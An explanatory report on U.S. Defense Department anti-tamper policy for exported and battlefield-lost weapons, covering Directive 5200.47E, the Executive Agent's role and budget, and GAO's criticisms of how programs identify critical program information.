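# Anti-tamper protection in exported U.S. weapon systems

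## What anti-tamper protection is and why exported weapons need it

Anti-tamper protection is engineering that makes a weapon hard to take apart and learn from. The United States builds it into missiles, aircraft and other equipment that it sells abroad or that its own forces may lose in battle. Officials give only generic examples in public: encrypted software, coatings that wreck a chip when removed, and self-destructing components.

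The governing policy is the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), better known as Directive 5200.47E. It defines anti-tamper as systems engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation of CPI in U.S. defense systems", in both their domestic and export versions. Despite its name, CPI, or critical program information, refers more to parts of the weapon itself than to documents about it. *Critical Program Information Identification* (2022), a presentation to an industry audience by the Pentagon's anti-tamper director, Randy Woods, gives a definition that covers software algorithms and specific hardware that give U.S. forces a technical advantage and would undermine that advantage if compromised.

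The department is concerned about exploitation through reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart, physically or in software, to learn how it works. Directive 5200.47E lists three harms that can result.

One risk of losing a weapon is that an enemy can study it to develop a countermeasure. *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) illustrates this with a hypothetical case. An American drone crashes in enemy territory, and overhead images show one of its advanced air-to-air missiles on the ground, apparently undamaged. The missile can overcome the enemy's jamming only because of special algorithms stored in its processor. If enemy engineers extract the algorithms, they can update their jammers, and every missile of that type loses its advantage against jamming, including those still in American storage.

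Another risk is unintended technology transfer, in which an adversary copies the weapon, as Soviet engineers did with the American AIM-9 missile. Copying a weapon is usually harder than defeating it. Knowing a single algorithm may be enough to defeat a missile, but building a working copy also requires manufacturing know-how, only part of which can be learned from a finished weapon.

The last harm is alteration, in which someone who understands a system well enough changes what it does. The directive gives no example, but the Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) describes export versions that lack capabilities U.S. law bars from export. If only software disables such a capability, an owner who removed the restriction would be altering the system.

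### How the hardware leaves U.S. control

U.S. weapons can leave U.S. control through export, theft, loss in combat or damage on routine missions, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. A U.S. Air Force pamphlet (2013) names foreign sales and battlefield losses as the two main sources of reverse engineering.

Sales follow one of two routes. In a foreign military sale, the U.S. government is the seller. It signs a contract called a Letter of Offer and Acceptance with the foreign government and supplies the weapon.

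In a direct commercial sale, an American company deals with the foreign buyer and needs a U.S. export license. The Pentagon reviews transfers for their effect on national security but cannot authorize them. The Departments of State and Commerce hold that power, according to the textbook of the Defense Security Cooperation University, or DSCU (2024).

Anti-tamper requirements apply on both routes. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which administers foreign military sales, passed on guidance to that effect in May 2000, according to its follow-up memorandum, *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Note Regarding Anti-Tamper (AT) Measures*. Buyers learn from a contract note in DSCA's *Foreign Military Sales* that the government may build anti-tamper protection into what they are buying, and that the protection will not interfere with operation or maintenance if they follow the technical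 documentation. That wording has been part of the standard terms of every foreign military sale since January 2011.

Huber and Scott give two reasons for exporting advanced weapons despite the risk to the secrets they contain. Longer production runs lower the price of each unit, and allies with the same equipment fight together more easily. Under the directive, anti-tamper is therefore meant both to protect secrets and to support sales that might otherwise be too risky to approve.

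Losses in battle are harder to plan for, and there can be many. One program office told GAO that it had lost an estimated 30 systems during military operations. The Defense Department had also reported that foreign parties were targeting that technology for reverse engineering. The program's manager still believed that the weapon needed no anti-tamper protection, because none of its critical technology was classified. The manager had misread the policy, which also covers unclassified technology.

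### The attacker with the weapon on a bench

Anti-tamper engineers have to assume an opponent who owns or has captured the hardware. That opponent can open the case, cut into the chips, attach probes and switch the system on as often as they like. A government can assign a laboratory and a team of specialists to the work. GAO reported the Defense Department's assessment that a growing number of countries could reverse-engineer U.S. technology and were actively trying to obtain it.

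*FMS Readiness*, a blog post about preparing weapons for export, points out that time is no obstacle to an attacker who has both physical possession of a system and administrator's rights over it. Unlike a burglar or a hacker, this attacker does not have to finish before someone notices. Having several copies also helps, because engineers with only one must be careful with it. A country that has bought a fleet, or recovered several wrecks, can ruin the first few to learn how to open the next.

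Even a loyal ally can expose a weapon's technology to an opponent if it suffers a theft, unknowingly employs a spy or loses the weapon in a war of its own. Designers also cannot count on a crash to destroy the technology. Huber and Scott argue that in most cases the United States has to assume an opponent has learned whatever it could from a lost system.

Most of the defenses that protect a weapon during development stay behind when it ships. *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023) lists these defenses as cyber controls, information controls, operational security, and physical and personnel security. They depend on American staff who can guard a building, vet an employee or watch a network. Filtering network traffic or cutting an attacker's connection doesn't stop an engineer from examining the hardware under a microscope. Someone who controls the machine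 can also try to read or replace the software that checks passwords.

According to Woods, three things still protect a system once it is outside U.S. control: embedded cybersecurity features, anti-tamper, and enhanced end-use monitoring, in which U.S. officials check how buyers store and account for their weapons. Monitoring needs the buyer's cooperation, so only features already built into a missile can protect it once an enemy has it.

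### Four verbs and one aim

The Department of Defense sums up its anti-tamper policy in four verbs: deter, impede, detect and respond. Its anti-tamper website defines deterring as discouraging an attempt before anyone makes it, impeding as delaying an attempt, detecting as identifying a tamper event, and responding as following the event with some action or penalty.

A hard, opaque coating on a chip impedes tampering because anyone who tries to remove it will probably damage the circuit underneath. A component that destroys itself when disturbed has to detect the disturbance and respond with no American present, and it cannot easily distinguish espionage from maintenance. Huber and Scott mention the trouble this causes at repair depots, where a technician may have to lift a lid with a primed explosive beneath it. Governments can also respond to tampering. The directive makes the Pentagon's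 policy chief responsible for changing international policy, where appropriate, after a tamper event, but it does not specify how the U.S. government would learn of one.

The mission statement of the Executive Agent, the office that manages anti-tamper work for the whole department, opens with the same verbs. As it appears in the Air & Space Forces Association's *DoD Anti-Taper Executive Agent* (2024), the statement then promises to "stop" alteration and "prevent" countermeasures. That language is stronger than the record supports. GAO said in 2004 that the techniques will not prevent exploitation and are meant to delay or discourage it. Huber and Scott, who advocated the technology, conceded that no technique is foolproof and recommended overlapping layers for that reason.

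Delay is still worth paying for because technical advantages expire. Huber and Scott give the example of a custom-made chip that commercial products will match within three to five years. Heavy protection for it would be a waste, because by the time an attacker got through, anyone could buy something as good. But if extracting a secret takes longer than the secret stays useful, delaying the attacker works as well as stopping them completely.

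Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, so a small design choice can sometimes add a long delay. Huber and Scott reproduce estimates from 1997, based on computing speeds now long out of date, in which a 40-bit key falls in 2 seconds, a 56-bit key in 35 hours, a 64-bit key in a year and an 80-bit key in 70,000 years.

These figures apply only to an attacker who tries one key after another. Someone with the weapon on a bench can instead look for the key inside it, because the system must decrypt its own software to run and so must hold the key at some point. If the attacker finds the key there, its length doesn't matter. Much of anti-tamper engineering consists of blocking shortcuts like this one, and the resulting delay is much harder to quantify. Any estimate also becomes outdated over the decades that an exported weapon may stay in service, and Woods includes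 the obsolescence of protections among the events that should make a program reassess them.

### What anti-tamper leaves to cybersecurity and trusted supply

Anti-tamper is one of several security disciplines that a weapons program has to practice, and outsiders easily confuse it with two others.

Cybersecurity deals mainly with people who try to access information or disrupt a system through its networks and interfaces. The Department of Defense's guidebook classifies cybersecurity as protection of information and anti-tamper as protection of technology. It reserves anti-tamper for reverse-engineering attacks on systems outside U.S. control, meaning those exported, lost, or left on the battlefield. Both use encryption, and the directive requires cryptographic protections to match the level of anti-tamper that the system needs.

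Trusted supply, which the department calls "trusted systems and networks", guards against sabotage before delivery. A hostile supplier or insider might hide malicious code in a component or install a counterfeit chip so that the weapon fails when its owner needs it. Woods calls this threat "malicious insertion" and contrasts it with reverse engineering, in which an adversary mostly tries to extract information from an American weapon after it has left the factory in perfect order.

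A part can therefore matter a great deal to one discipline and very little to the other. Woods notes that the search for critical program information may identify training or maintenance equipment, which may contain a technical advantage even though no mission depends on it. A search for mission-critical parts may identify components that the weapon fails without but that every country already has, so an enemy learns nothing by taking one apart.

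### From memorandum to directive

The idea that a weapon's secrets need protection after delivery is older than the anti-tamper program. A 1994 Pentagon manual called for programs to protect essential technology throughout a system's life. Huber and Scott complained that, in practice, program managers took this to mean guarding information during development and early fielding. Few saw any reason to build protection into the product.

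That changed, on paper, in February 1999, when Jacques Gansler, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, signed a memorandum calling for anti-tamper techniques in acquisition programs. He ordered a team to draft a policy and told the services to find out how much such protection their existing weapons had. The timing reflected the worries of a decade in which Washington was encouraging exports of its latest equipment and U.S. forces were deploying abroad far more often than during the Cold War.

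GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) describes a second memorandum, issued in 2000, that asked programs to assess routinely whether their technologies were critical and needed protection. A third made the Air Force the Executive Agent in 2001. For years afterward, the policy rested largely on memoranda. One military service's anti-tamper contact told GAO that program managers might disregard the memoranda because they were so broad, and GAO pressed the department for formal direction.

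The department issued Directive 5200.47E on September 4, 2015. The directive cancelled the February 1999 memorandum and another from January 2001, and designated the Secretary of the Air Force as Executive Agent. The department amended it in December 2020. In November 2022 Woods told industry that another update was under way to clarify who is responsible for "hands-on" threats to equipment outside U.S. control. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, the name used in its *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026).

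### What the government keeps secret

The United States acknowledges that it uses anti-tamper techniques but does not disclose which ones protect a given weapon. Huber and Scott described this as U.S. policy in 1999 and attributed it to the techniques' fragility, since an attacker who knows which ones are in use is already partway to defeating them. In 2004, GAO gave the same reason why such details are usually classified, and added that some are under the tighter restrictions of special access programs. The Air Force pamphlet requires every anti-tamper plan to be classified at least SECRET. The plan lists a program's critical technology, the protections for it and how the program will test them.

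Cipher designers follow the opposite rule. They want a system to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and they publish their designs so that others can try to break them. Anti-tamper protections cannot be tested this way, at least not in public. Outsiders can read the policy, the generic examples and the complaints that auditors collected, but they cannot check how long any particular protection would last. GAO's published audits do not provide that information either. For its 2008 report, GAO interviewed officials from a range of weapons programs but did not evaluate whether any of those programs had enough protection.

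## Who runs the program and who pays for it

Department of Defense Directive 5200.47E divides anti-tamper work among seven offices or groups of offices. Most of them write guidance, supply information or confirm that someone else has met a requirement. Individual weapons programs provide most of the engineers who design the protection and most of the money that pays for it, but the directive's list of duties does not mention the programs' managers.

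### Duties under the directive

An under secretary of defense is responsible for overall policy, directs the Executive Agent, and approves the strategy for developing new anti-tamper technology. In 2015 this was the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, a post the department split in two in 2018. In December 2020 the department made one of the successors, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, responsible for the directive. It did not rewrite the list of duties, so the directive still assigns them to the old post.

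The Secretary of the Air Force has nine duties as Executive Agent. They include writing technical guidance, training the acquisition workforce, making sure programs have usable protective technology to choose from, and maintaining the rules for what anti-tamper information is secret. The Executive Agent also compares anti-tamper plans from across the department to see whether programs that use the same technology give it equivalent protection, which the department calls horizontal protection. Before a system goes abroad, the Executive Agent confirms that it has met its anti-tamper requirements.

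The Defense Department's components, which are the military services, the defense agencies and its other main parts, do the detailed work. Each component head sets up an office to manage anti-tamper budgets and security. The component follows the Executive Agent's guidance to determine what protection its systems need, then designs, installs and tests that protection. It must also evaluate the result independently of the program that produced it.

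The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, recommends technologies and tools. It also confirms that a system's encryption is as strong as its level of anti-tamper protection requires. The Under Secretary for Intelligence collects and distributes intelligence relevant to anti-tamper work. The Under Secretary for Policy is the department's focal point for export controls and runs the process meant to ensure that no system with critical program information leaves the country before meeting its anti-tamper requirements.

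Two Low Observable/Counter Low Observable committees, which deal with stealth technology and the means of detecting it, also take part in anti-tamper decisions. The acquisition under secretary chairs the Executive Committee and makes strategic anti-tamper decisions in that role. The Director of Special Programs, who is responsible for anti-tamper on the department's most restricted programs, chairs the Tri-Service Committee and confirms horizontal protection in that role.

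The Executive Committee was giving program managers orders long before the directive. In a 2004 report, GAO described two managers who had declared that their systems contained no critical technology. The committee told both to reconsider and apply anti-tamper protection, and one had to do so to export the system. At the time, the committee reviewed only exports that involved stealth. The directive's wording on horizontal protection is not limited to stealth.

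### Where authority is split

The program manager first decides whether the system contains anything that needs protection. If it does, the manager selects the protection, pays for it and records the choice in a classified annex to the program's protection plan. The milestone decision authority, the official who approves the program's move from one phase to the next, must also approve the choice. Some service and program officials told GAO for its 2008 report that milestone reviews did not always cover anti-tamper protection.

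A manager who decides there is nothing to protect can end the process at the first step. In 2004 a military official told GAO that such a manager did not need the agreement of the service's anti-tamper contact. By 2008 the manager was supposed to request agreement from either the component's anti-tamper office or the Executive Agent. This added an outside check, but a small office that receives such a request still depends largely on the program's own account of its technology.

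The Executive Agent has had trouble tracking anti-tamper protection across the department. In 2001 the department asked programs what they had identified as critical and whether they had protected it. Some programs did not reply, nobody checked the answers that came in, and in 2004 the Executive Agent had no plans to update them. The directive now makes the Executive Agent responsible for comparing anti-tamper plans. If two programs protect the same technology unequally, the Executive Agent "informs" the Tri-Service Committee and the milestone decision authority, but the directive does not authorize it to order a change.

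The Executive Agent's main leverage is its role in approvals. Every acquisition program and foreign sale involving critical program information needs a validated anti-tamper plan, according to the Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which explains the program's research budget to Congress. The Executive Agent pays for the experts who review those plans. A program also needs the Executive Agent's confirmation to export its weapon.

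Some of these checks overlap. Both the National Security Agency and the Executive Agent confirm that encryption matches the level of anti-tamper protection, and both the policy office and the Executive Agent have a role before export. The directive requires them to coordinate but does not specify whose view prevails if they disagree.

The Air Force writes anti-tamper guidance for the whole Defense Department as Executive Agent, and it also runs a component office that oversees anti-tamper on its own programs. A single budget line pays for both roles. This arrangement saves money on duplicate laboratories and specialists, but it also means that the Air Force reviews its own programs when it judges whether protection is consistent across the department.

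### Staff and money

Individual weapons programs and the Executive Agent's central budget both fund anti-tamper work. The central budget pays for guidance, training, reviews of programs' plans, and research into techniques that many programs could use. Weapons programs pay to protect their own systems, usually without separate funds for the purpose. One program in GAO's 2004 report expected to need $87 million, more than ten times the Executive Agent's annual budget.

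In 2004 the Executive Agent had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year. The services' anti-tamper contacts had other jobs as well. GAO asked the department to study whether this organization and its resources were adequate. The department agreed, but the recommendation was still open in January 2008, when the Executive Agent's office had four staff.

The Air Force does not seem to have planned for much growth in anti-tamper spending. Its *Exhibit R-2a, RDT&E Project Justification* (2005) projected about $8 million a year through fiscal 2011. Actual spending had reached $20.4 million by fiscal 2009, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), and it more than doubled the year after.

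The Air Force gave two reasons in that exhibit. The workload of reviewing plans had been growing since late fiscal 2003 and required more experts. From fiscal 2009 there was also extra money to develop new techniques that would take up less space, use less power and be harder for a state with the best reverse-engineering tools to detect. In 2010 the Executive Agent planned only to supplement existing research projects, but a year later it intended to issue its own research contracts.

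The Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) lists $42.3 million for the program in fiscal 2011, about half of it for technology contracts run from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of U.S. nuclear weapons, was to receive about $4.9 million for assessing anti-tamper technology and evaluating programs' protection. A Navy center in Crane, Indiana, was to receive $4.3 million for assessments. Verifying and validating the protection that programs had installed accounted for $4.2 million, a tenth of the total.

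The public can no longer see that much detail. In the 2019 exhibit, the Air Force divided its $47.2 million request for fiscal 2020 into only three parts: $36.0 million for the Executive Agent's technical work and evaluations, $6.1 million for program management, and $5.1 million for technology for the Air Force's own weapons. It said any further breakdown was classified. The exhibit also gives no head count.

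HigherGov's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency*, a page in a commercial database of government spending, lists annual totals for later years, through the fiscal 2026 request. The newest figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the research budget the administration sent to Congress in April 2026. The table shows the Air Force line for selected years, not adjusted for inflation.

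| Fiscal year | Air Force anti-tamper line ($ million) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8.5 | Air Force, 2005 |
| 2009 | 20.4 | Air Force, 2010 |
| 2010 | 45.8 | Air Force, 2011 |
| 2014 | 25.7 | HigherGov |
| 2016 | 25.9 | HigherGov |
| 2018 | 37.3 | Air Force, 2019 |
| 2020 | 46.9 | HigherGov |
| 2022 | 50.7 | HigherGov |
| 2024 | 49.3 | HigherGov |
| 2025 | 65.4 | Department of War |
| 2026 (enacted) | 62.8 | Department of War |
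| 2027 (requested) | 130.6 | Department of War |

The request for fiscal 2027 is more than double the amount Congress approved for 2026. The budget document lists only amounts and does not explain the increase, which could pay for a new laboratory, more research or more reviews.

The Army and Navy have smaller budget lines. For fiscal 2027, the Army asked for $6.6 million, down from $8.4 million the year before, and the Navy asked for $3.5 million. The three lines total about $141 million, roughly 0.04 percent of the department's request for research and development. That total excludes what individual programs spend to protect their own weapons, which nobody reports publicly as a single figure. GAO noted in 2004 that the department had not systematically collected these costs, and program officials said the costs were hard to separate from other development and production costs.

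### The dispute over binding direction

In 2008, anti-tamper policy was still based on memoranda. The department's main acquisition instruction mentioned anti-tamper, and a guidebook described it in general terms. GAO found that the department's components were filling the gap with their own projects, which other components did not always accept.

The Missile Defense Agency built a model to help managers decide how much protection a technology needed. The Executive Agent and the services found it too long and complex, and the Executive Agent took over the work. The Navy was setting up a database of everything that programs across the Defense Department had identified as critical, which many officials hoped would make coordination possible. The Army contributed to it. The Missile Defense Agency used the database to check its own lists but would not add to it unless the department made everyone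 do so, partly because its information was too highly classified for the system. The Air Force, which was in charge of coordinating anti-tamper for the whole department, was not contributing either, because some of its commands had yet to agree.

GAO recommended department-wide direction explaining how to carry out the policy and defining its main terms. The department refused in a letter dated December 20, 2007, mainly because it held that the matter belonged to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. The Under Secretary was responsible for Instruction 5200.39, the general rules on protecting critical program information, and was already revising it. The department said it would update a manual and add a section on anti-tamper once that revision was finished.

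GAO was not persuaded, because the department had given no completion date and disagreements among the components over what counted as critical program information had already long delayed the instruction. GAO also wanted the acquisition under secretary, whose office had issued the original memoranda, to help write the new rules. It said the department should adopt interim measures if the delays continued.

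The department also disclosed in its letter that the Executive Agent had proposed a rule for the revised instruction. Programs with critical technology would have to use appropriate anti-tamper protection unless the milestone decision authority waived the requirement in writing.

GAO eventually marked its recommendation as implemented, on fairly weak grounds. The department was still writing a manual that would include anti-tamper guidance and expected to finish it by October 2013. Directive 5200.47E, issued in September 2015, did not list that manual among its references.

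The directive met part of GAO's request because it applies to every component and assigns responsibilities. However, it relies on Instruction 5200.39 to define critical program information and leaves the method to guidance from the Executive Agent. It calls for anti-tamper "when warranted", which gives programs more discretion than the written-waiver rule would have.

Woods announced an update to the directive in 2022, but the department was still posting the December 2020 version in May 2025. HigherGov's summary of the fiscal 2026 budget that the department released in June 2025 still cites Directive 5200.47E as the basis for the Executive Agent's work.

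### From handbook to framework

The Executive Agent and others have produced several working documents that rank below formal policy. Implementation guidelines from 2000 called for anti-tamper measures in the requirements of all new and upgraded programs, but exempted programs past the design phase or in full production unless the responsible official decided otherwise. A handbook for program managers followed, but some managers did not know it existed. Because it contained classified information, the department had to check that an office could store it safely before sending a copy. Procedures drafted in March 2002, which would have been mandatory, were still not final when GAO reported two years later.

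In 2007 the Executive Agent was drafting classified standard guidelines on what protection the department expected and roughly what it would cost. Programs were to get this information early enough to include it in a request for contractors' bids. The department later issued anti-tamper guidelines for program managers and offered a two-day course on specifying, designing and evaluating protection.

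The current technical guidance is called the AT Framework. DoD ATEA's *Anti-Tamper Framework Training*, a web page from the Executive Agent's office, announces it along with a list of components and frequently asked questions. The page lists twelve training sessions between February and July 2025, some on the Framework and some from the office's short course. The Framework training covers security processes, analyses and anti-tamper techniques. In the second half, students work through a case study, applying the guidance to a fictional system from before development begins.

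The office also scheduled a conference for April 21–23, 2026, at a Johns Hopkins University site in Laurel, Maryland. DoD ATEA's *Announcing the 2026 DoD Anti-Tamper Conference* gives the theme as 25 years of anti-tamper, counted from the Air Force's appointment as Executive Agent in 2001. Admission was free, but applicants needed a security clearance and a verified need to know.

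## Identifying the technology that needs protection

Foreign engineers would learn nothing new from most of the technology in a modern weapon. GAO noted in both of its reports that protecting every technology is not feasible, so a program has to identify the few that justify the expense before anyone designs protections for them.

The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), better known as Instruction 5200.39, sets the rules for identifying technology that needs protection. By its definition, critical program information must contribute to U.S. forces' technical advantage. Programs must look for it early and again as the design changes.

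Some programs will find no critical program information, according to *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a Defense Acquisition University training page for people who run weapons programs. Every program should still produce a document, either an approved list of this information or a decision that the fielded system contains none.

### An invented missile

Suppose the United States sells an ally 1,000 missiles, delivers them all at once and expects them to stay in service for 25 years. A processor in each missile runs an algorithm that rejects jamming, so the missile can keep following its target while an enemy transmits signals meant to confuse it. Program managers expect the algorithm to stay critical for 10 years after delivery, because they assume other countries will have something as good by then. All 1,000 missiles carry the same algorithm, so an opponent needs to open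 only one.

### From a threshold to an approved list

The program first determines where the United States is ahead by identifying thresholds, which the Department of Defense's guidebook defines as levels of capability or performance beyond what is commercially available or in adversaries' inventories. Engineers take these from intelligence on foreign technology, the guides that specify which facts about a system are secret, and the department's guidance on international transfers. If there have already been sales abroad, they also check the conditions on the export licenses. The public guidance gives no numerical thresholds. For the invented missile, a threshold might be the strongest jamming that any known foreign missile can withstand.

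If the missile exceeds that threshold, the program has to find out what inside it is responsible. Early in development there may be only a requirement, such as tracking a target through jamming of a given strength. Once a design exists, engineers can trace the requirement to the seeker in the missile's nose, then to the seeker's processor, and finally to one algorithm in the processor's software. The guidance is to trace it to the lowest level that the state of the design allows. A program that stopped at the seeker would also have to protect the seeker's housing and power supply.

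According to the Defense Acquisition University, an element may qualify for protection if it provides a clear technological advantage in war or if another program has already identified it as critical. A method or production process may also qualify, but only if it is unique to the U.S. government or industry, critical to the system's performance, and impossible to replace with another method. A jamming algorithm, for example, would fail the last condition if a published algorithm could do the same job.

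Engineers search the Acquisition Security Database to find out what other programs have identified. It stores lists of critical program information and the plans for protecting it. The database runs on the department's secret-level network, and users need a specific reason for access. A match suggests that the item is critical, and engineers can use it to see whom to consult.

The program then classifies its critical program information as "organic" if the program created it, or "inherited" if it came with a component from another weapon. Suppose the missile's designers had reused a seeker from an older missile that only U.S. forces ever had. The seeker's algorithm would already be protected, but nobody would have chosen those protections with export in mind. The inheriting program therefore has to reassess how likely an adversary is to obtain the new weapon and how much damage a compromise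 would do, and add protection if necessary.

The program manager approves the list and puts it in the program protection plan and the anti-tamper plan. Once the milestone decision authority approves those plans, the program enters the items in the database. The level of protection each item needs is calculated separately.

Woods explained in 2023 that the technology needing protection in an exported weapon is identified at two points. The program reviews its own system during development. After a foreign government asks to buy the weapon, when the design may already be finished, the Pentagon's technology security reviewers or the Departments of State or Commerce may attach conditions that identify additional technology to protect.

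### What does not qualify

The guidebook excludes a good deal of information that an adversary would like to have:

- personal, health, financial and logistics information
- operational data, such as waypoints and target locations
- a system's performance, vulnerabilities and weaknesses
- designs and manufacturing details
- unmodified commercial products
- encryption, and systems that handle or transfer data at different classification levels

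The Department of Defense excludes each item for at least one of these reasons: it is not a capability, its loss would not give an adversary technology to improve its own forces or counter American ones, or it is not on the weapon or its supporting equipment. A missile's blueprint, for example, could reveal as much as the missile itself, but it stays in an office or on a company's network, where the rules for classified or controlled information apply.

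Vulnerabilities are excluded because they are not capabilities, even though an enemy needs them to develop countermeasures. The department protects knowledge of vulnerabilities by classifying it. Anti-tamper protection may still keep an attacker from discovering them by examining the hardware.

Unmodified commercial products do not need anti-tamper protection, because an adversary can buy them. If the hypothetical missile uses an ordinary commercial processor, the list of technology to protect includes the algorithm but not the processor. Woods placed critical program information only in a system's custom hardware and software. His example was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. During development, the critical design may exist on an engineer's computer, on the device that loads it and on the chip. Only the copy on the chip is a candidate for anti-tamper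 protection, because only the chip goes into the weapon.

Export restrictions on a technology do not automatically make it critical program information. Woods gave the example of an infrared camera, which may need permission to go to certain countries.

### When several weapons share a technology

If an American drone uses the same algorithm as a missile but the drone's program has not protected it, an opponent who wants to defeat the missile can try to recover the algorithm from a crashed drone. The missile program's spending on protecting the algorithm would then have achieved very little.

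Horizontal protection is meant to prevent this. It depends on programs reaching the same conclusion about what is critical, which the Department of Defense's instruction calls horizontal identification. According to the guidebook, this is difficult because each program has historically decided for itself. Besides the database, the department has a Horizontal Protection Guide with examples of critical items that programs can compare with their own.

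Programs with similar technology have to negotiate a common level of risk, but they can use different protections to reach it. A system that stays on American bases may need less protection than an exported one.

The database is useful only if programs fill it in. Instruction 5200.39 requires every component to contribute, whereas the Navy's earlier database was voluntary. The public guidance includes no compliance figures. Because the database is on a secret-level network, it also cannot hold anything classified above secret, so some of the most sensitive technologies may be missing from the place most programs would look.

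### Errors that GAO found

For its 2004 report, GAO collected data and interviewed officials from 17 programs, mostly between early and mid-2003. The Defense Department had identified some of these programs as experienced with the anti-tamper policy, and GAO found the others itself. Twelve programs reported having critical technologies, and GAO reviewed six of those programs in depth. It also interviewed intelligence officials who help programs identify critical technologies. Because the programs were not a random sample, the cases illustrate possible problems but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

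One program manager reported 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. The original list would have spread money and specialists over hundreds of items that did not need them. Another manager declared an entire system to be one critical technology, which did not show engineers where to put the protection. The agency recommended breaking that system down and identified about 15 technologies inside it.

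An intelligence official also described two services that used the same critical technology, but only one had identified it as critical and protected it. The official speculated that an adversary could have learned enough from the unprotected system to compromise both. The services eventually protected both systems, but the official warned that the same thing could happen again.

The manager of the program that had lost an estimated 30 systems mistakenly ruled out unclassified technology from the start, so the program added no protection despite the losses and known foreign interest.

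GAO returned to the subject in 2007 and interviewed officials from 14 program offices. It held structured interviews with seven that were considering or using anti-tamper protection. It chose the other seven because they were not on the department's lists of such programs. Including them was sensible, since a program that has overlooked its critical technology is unlikely to be on those lists.

The results were still uneven. One Air Force office had spent two years trying different approaches, including teams of experts, to produce its list. The Army had set up a research center to help its programs, but Army officials said the center's approach led to undercounting. Officials in one office had identified critical program information in their system but knew of a similar system in another service whose program had identified none. Contractors who worked for several services asked why one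 service protected a technology that another did not consider critical. GAO reported what officials told it and did not examine the hardware, so it could not establish which office was right.

In 2004, GAO recommended that technical experts centrally review every program's list of technology needing protection. The Defense Department instead proposed a standard identification process and said it would monitor how programs used it. GAO replied that this would be an improvement but that somebody still needed to see all the lists together.

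The Executive Agent's later duty to compare anti-tamper plans across the department partly answers that criticism. However, a program that wrongly decides it has nothing critical would normally have no plan to compare, so the Executive Agent could miss the error that the central review was supposed to catch.

### Competing definitions

Some of these disagreements were about the meaning of "critical program information". In 2008, GAO reported that the Executive Agent took the term to include all critical technologies, while the Army counted only those that were state of the art. The Navy used the term for software and called hardware "critical technology". One joint program included companies' proprietary information. Because contributors were listing different kinds of things, a shared database could not give a reliable comparison.

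The term "critical program information" dates from 1997. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting “Critical Program Information” Within DoD*, a 2008 version of the instruction applied it to any element whose compromise could seriously degrade a mission, shorten the system's useful life in combat, reduce technological advantage, "significantly alter program direction", or help an adversary defeat or copy the technology. An element could therefore qualify because its compromise would disrupt the program, even if it gave troops no technical advantage. The 2015 definition is narrower because it requires an element to contribute to that advantage.

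In his 2022 presentation, Woods showed that the department's rules for special access programs and for international technology transfers still used versions of the older wording. An official reviewing an export and an engineer designing its protection could therefore both follow their own rules correctly and end up with different lists. A year later, Woods reported that more than 100 documents issued by the department and its components used the term. Some relied on the 2008 definition, some on the 2015 one, and some on neither.

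Woods's first proposed solution was a separate term for the anti-tamper community, "technology advantage elements." It would have covered the elements of the finished weapon or its supporting equipment whose reverse engineering would undermine American technological superiority. Anti-tamper engineers would have had a list limited to what they can protect, but the department would have had one more term to keep consistent with the others.

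By October 2023 Woods was presenting a different solution, with one definition for everybody and adjectives to mark the parts that concern each group. For example, critical program information on the finished weapon would be called "resident". He argued that a critical technology exists from the start of the program and needs protection throughout, although the kind of protection changes.

The draft of the new definition was almost identical to the 2015 definition. It kept the phrase "may include, but are not limited to", which Woods had just identified as a possible source of confusion.

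Neither proposal appears in the instruction. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, had entries up to September 1, 2026 and still showed the 2015 text, last changed in October 2020. The department did reissue its rules for special access programs in September 2024, which gave it an opportunity to replace the older definition there.

### The cost of listing too much

GAO worried mainly that programs miss technologies that need protection, while contractors have worried that programs protect too much. The contractors' trade association, the National Defense Industrial Association, told the department that identification was often inaccurate and hard to repeat, and it wanted to limit the expanding definition of critical program information. Woods summarized the industry's view as "unnecessary anti-tamper hurts the warfighter", on the reasoning that money spent protecting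 old technology can't be spent on new capability.

Both concerns are reasonable, but an unnecessary listing is easier to correct than an omission. A program can remove an unnecessary item later and save whatever it has not yet spent, but it cannot take back an unprotected algorithm that an adversary has extracted. This favors including doubtful items early, when protection is still fairly easy to add to the design. That approach works only if programs also remove items that no longer belong, and the department's procedure for doing so is poorly developed.

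### Removing a designation

A technology stops being critical when it no longer gives U.S. forces an advantage, usually because other countries or commercial suppliers have caught up. Under the guidebook, programs should check for this before each acquisition milestone and major technical review, while the weapon is in service, and whenever its hardware or software is updated.

Other events also call for reassessing the list. A plan to export a weapon, or new foreign interest in it, may require more protection. Woods includes a known compromise among these events, since it can change the need to protect a capability. But a compromised technology shouldn't automatically come off the list, because one adversary may have it while others do not.

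In 2023 Woods acknowledged that Instruction 5200.39 does not make anyone responsible for removing designations or confirming that they are still valid. A working group had been discussing criteria for removal since at least 2022, and the department planned to add a section on removal to its guidebook. Without a clear duty, a manager has little reason to remove an item, because removing one too soon might attract blame and keeping an outdated one probably won't. Removal also affects any other program that uses the technology.

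If the estimate for the invented missile is correct, the algorithm comes off the list after year 10, with 15 years of service remaining. Its protection has to last for 10,000 of the fleet's 25,000 missile-years. The estimate could easily be wrong. If foreign engineers catch up in year 6, the program will keep protecting something they already know until someone notices. If the advantage lasts 15 years, removing the designation on schedule would leave a valuable secret without up-to-date protection.

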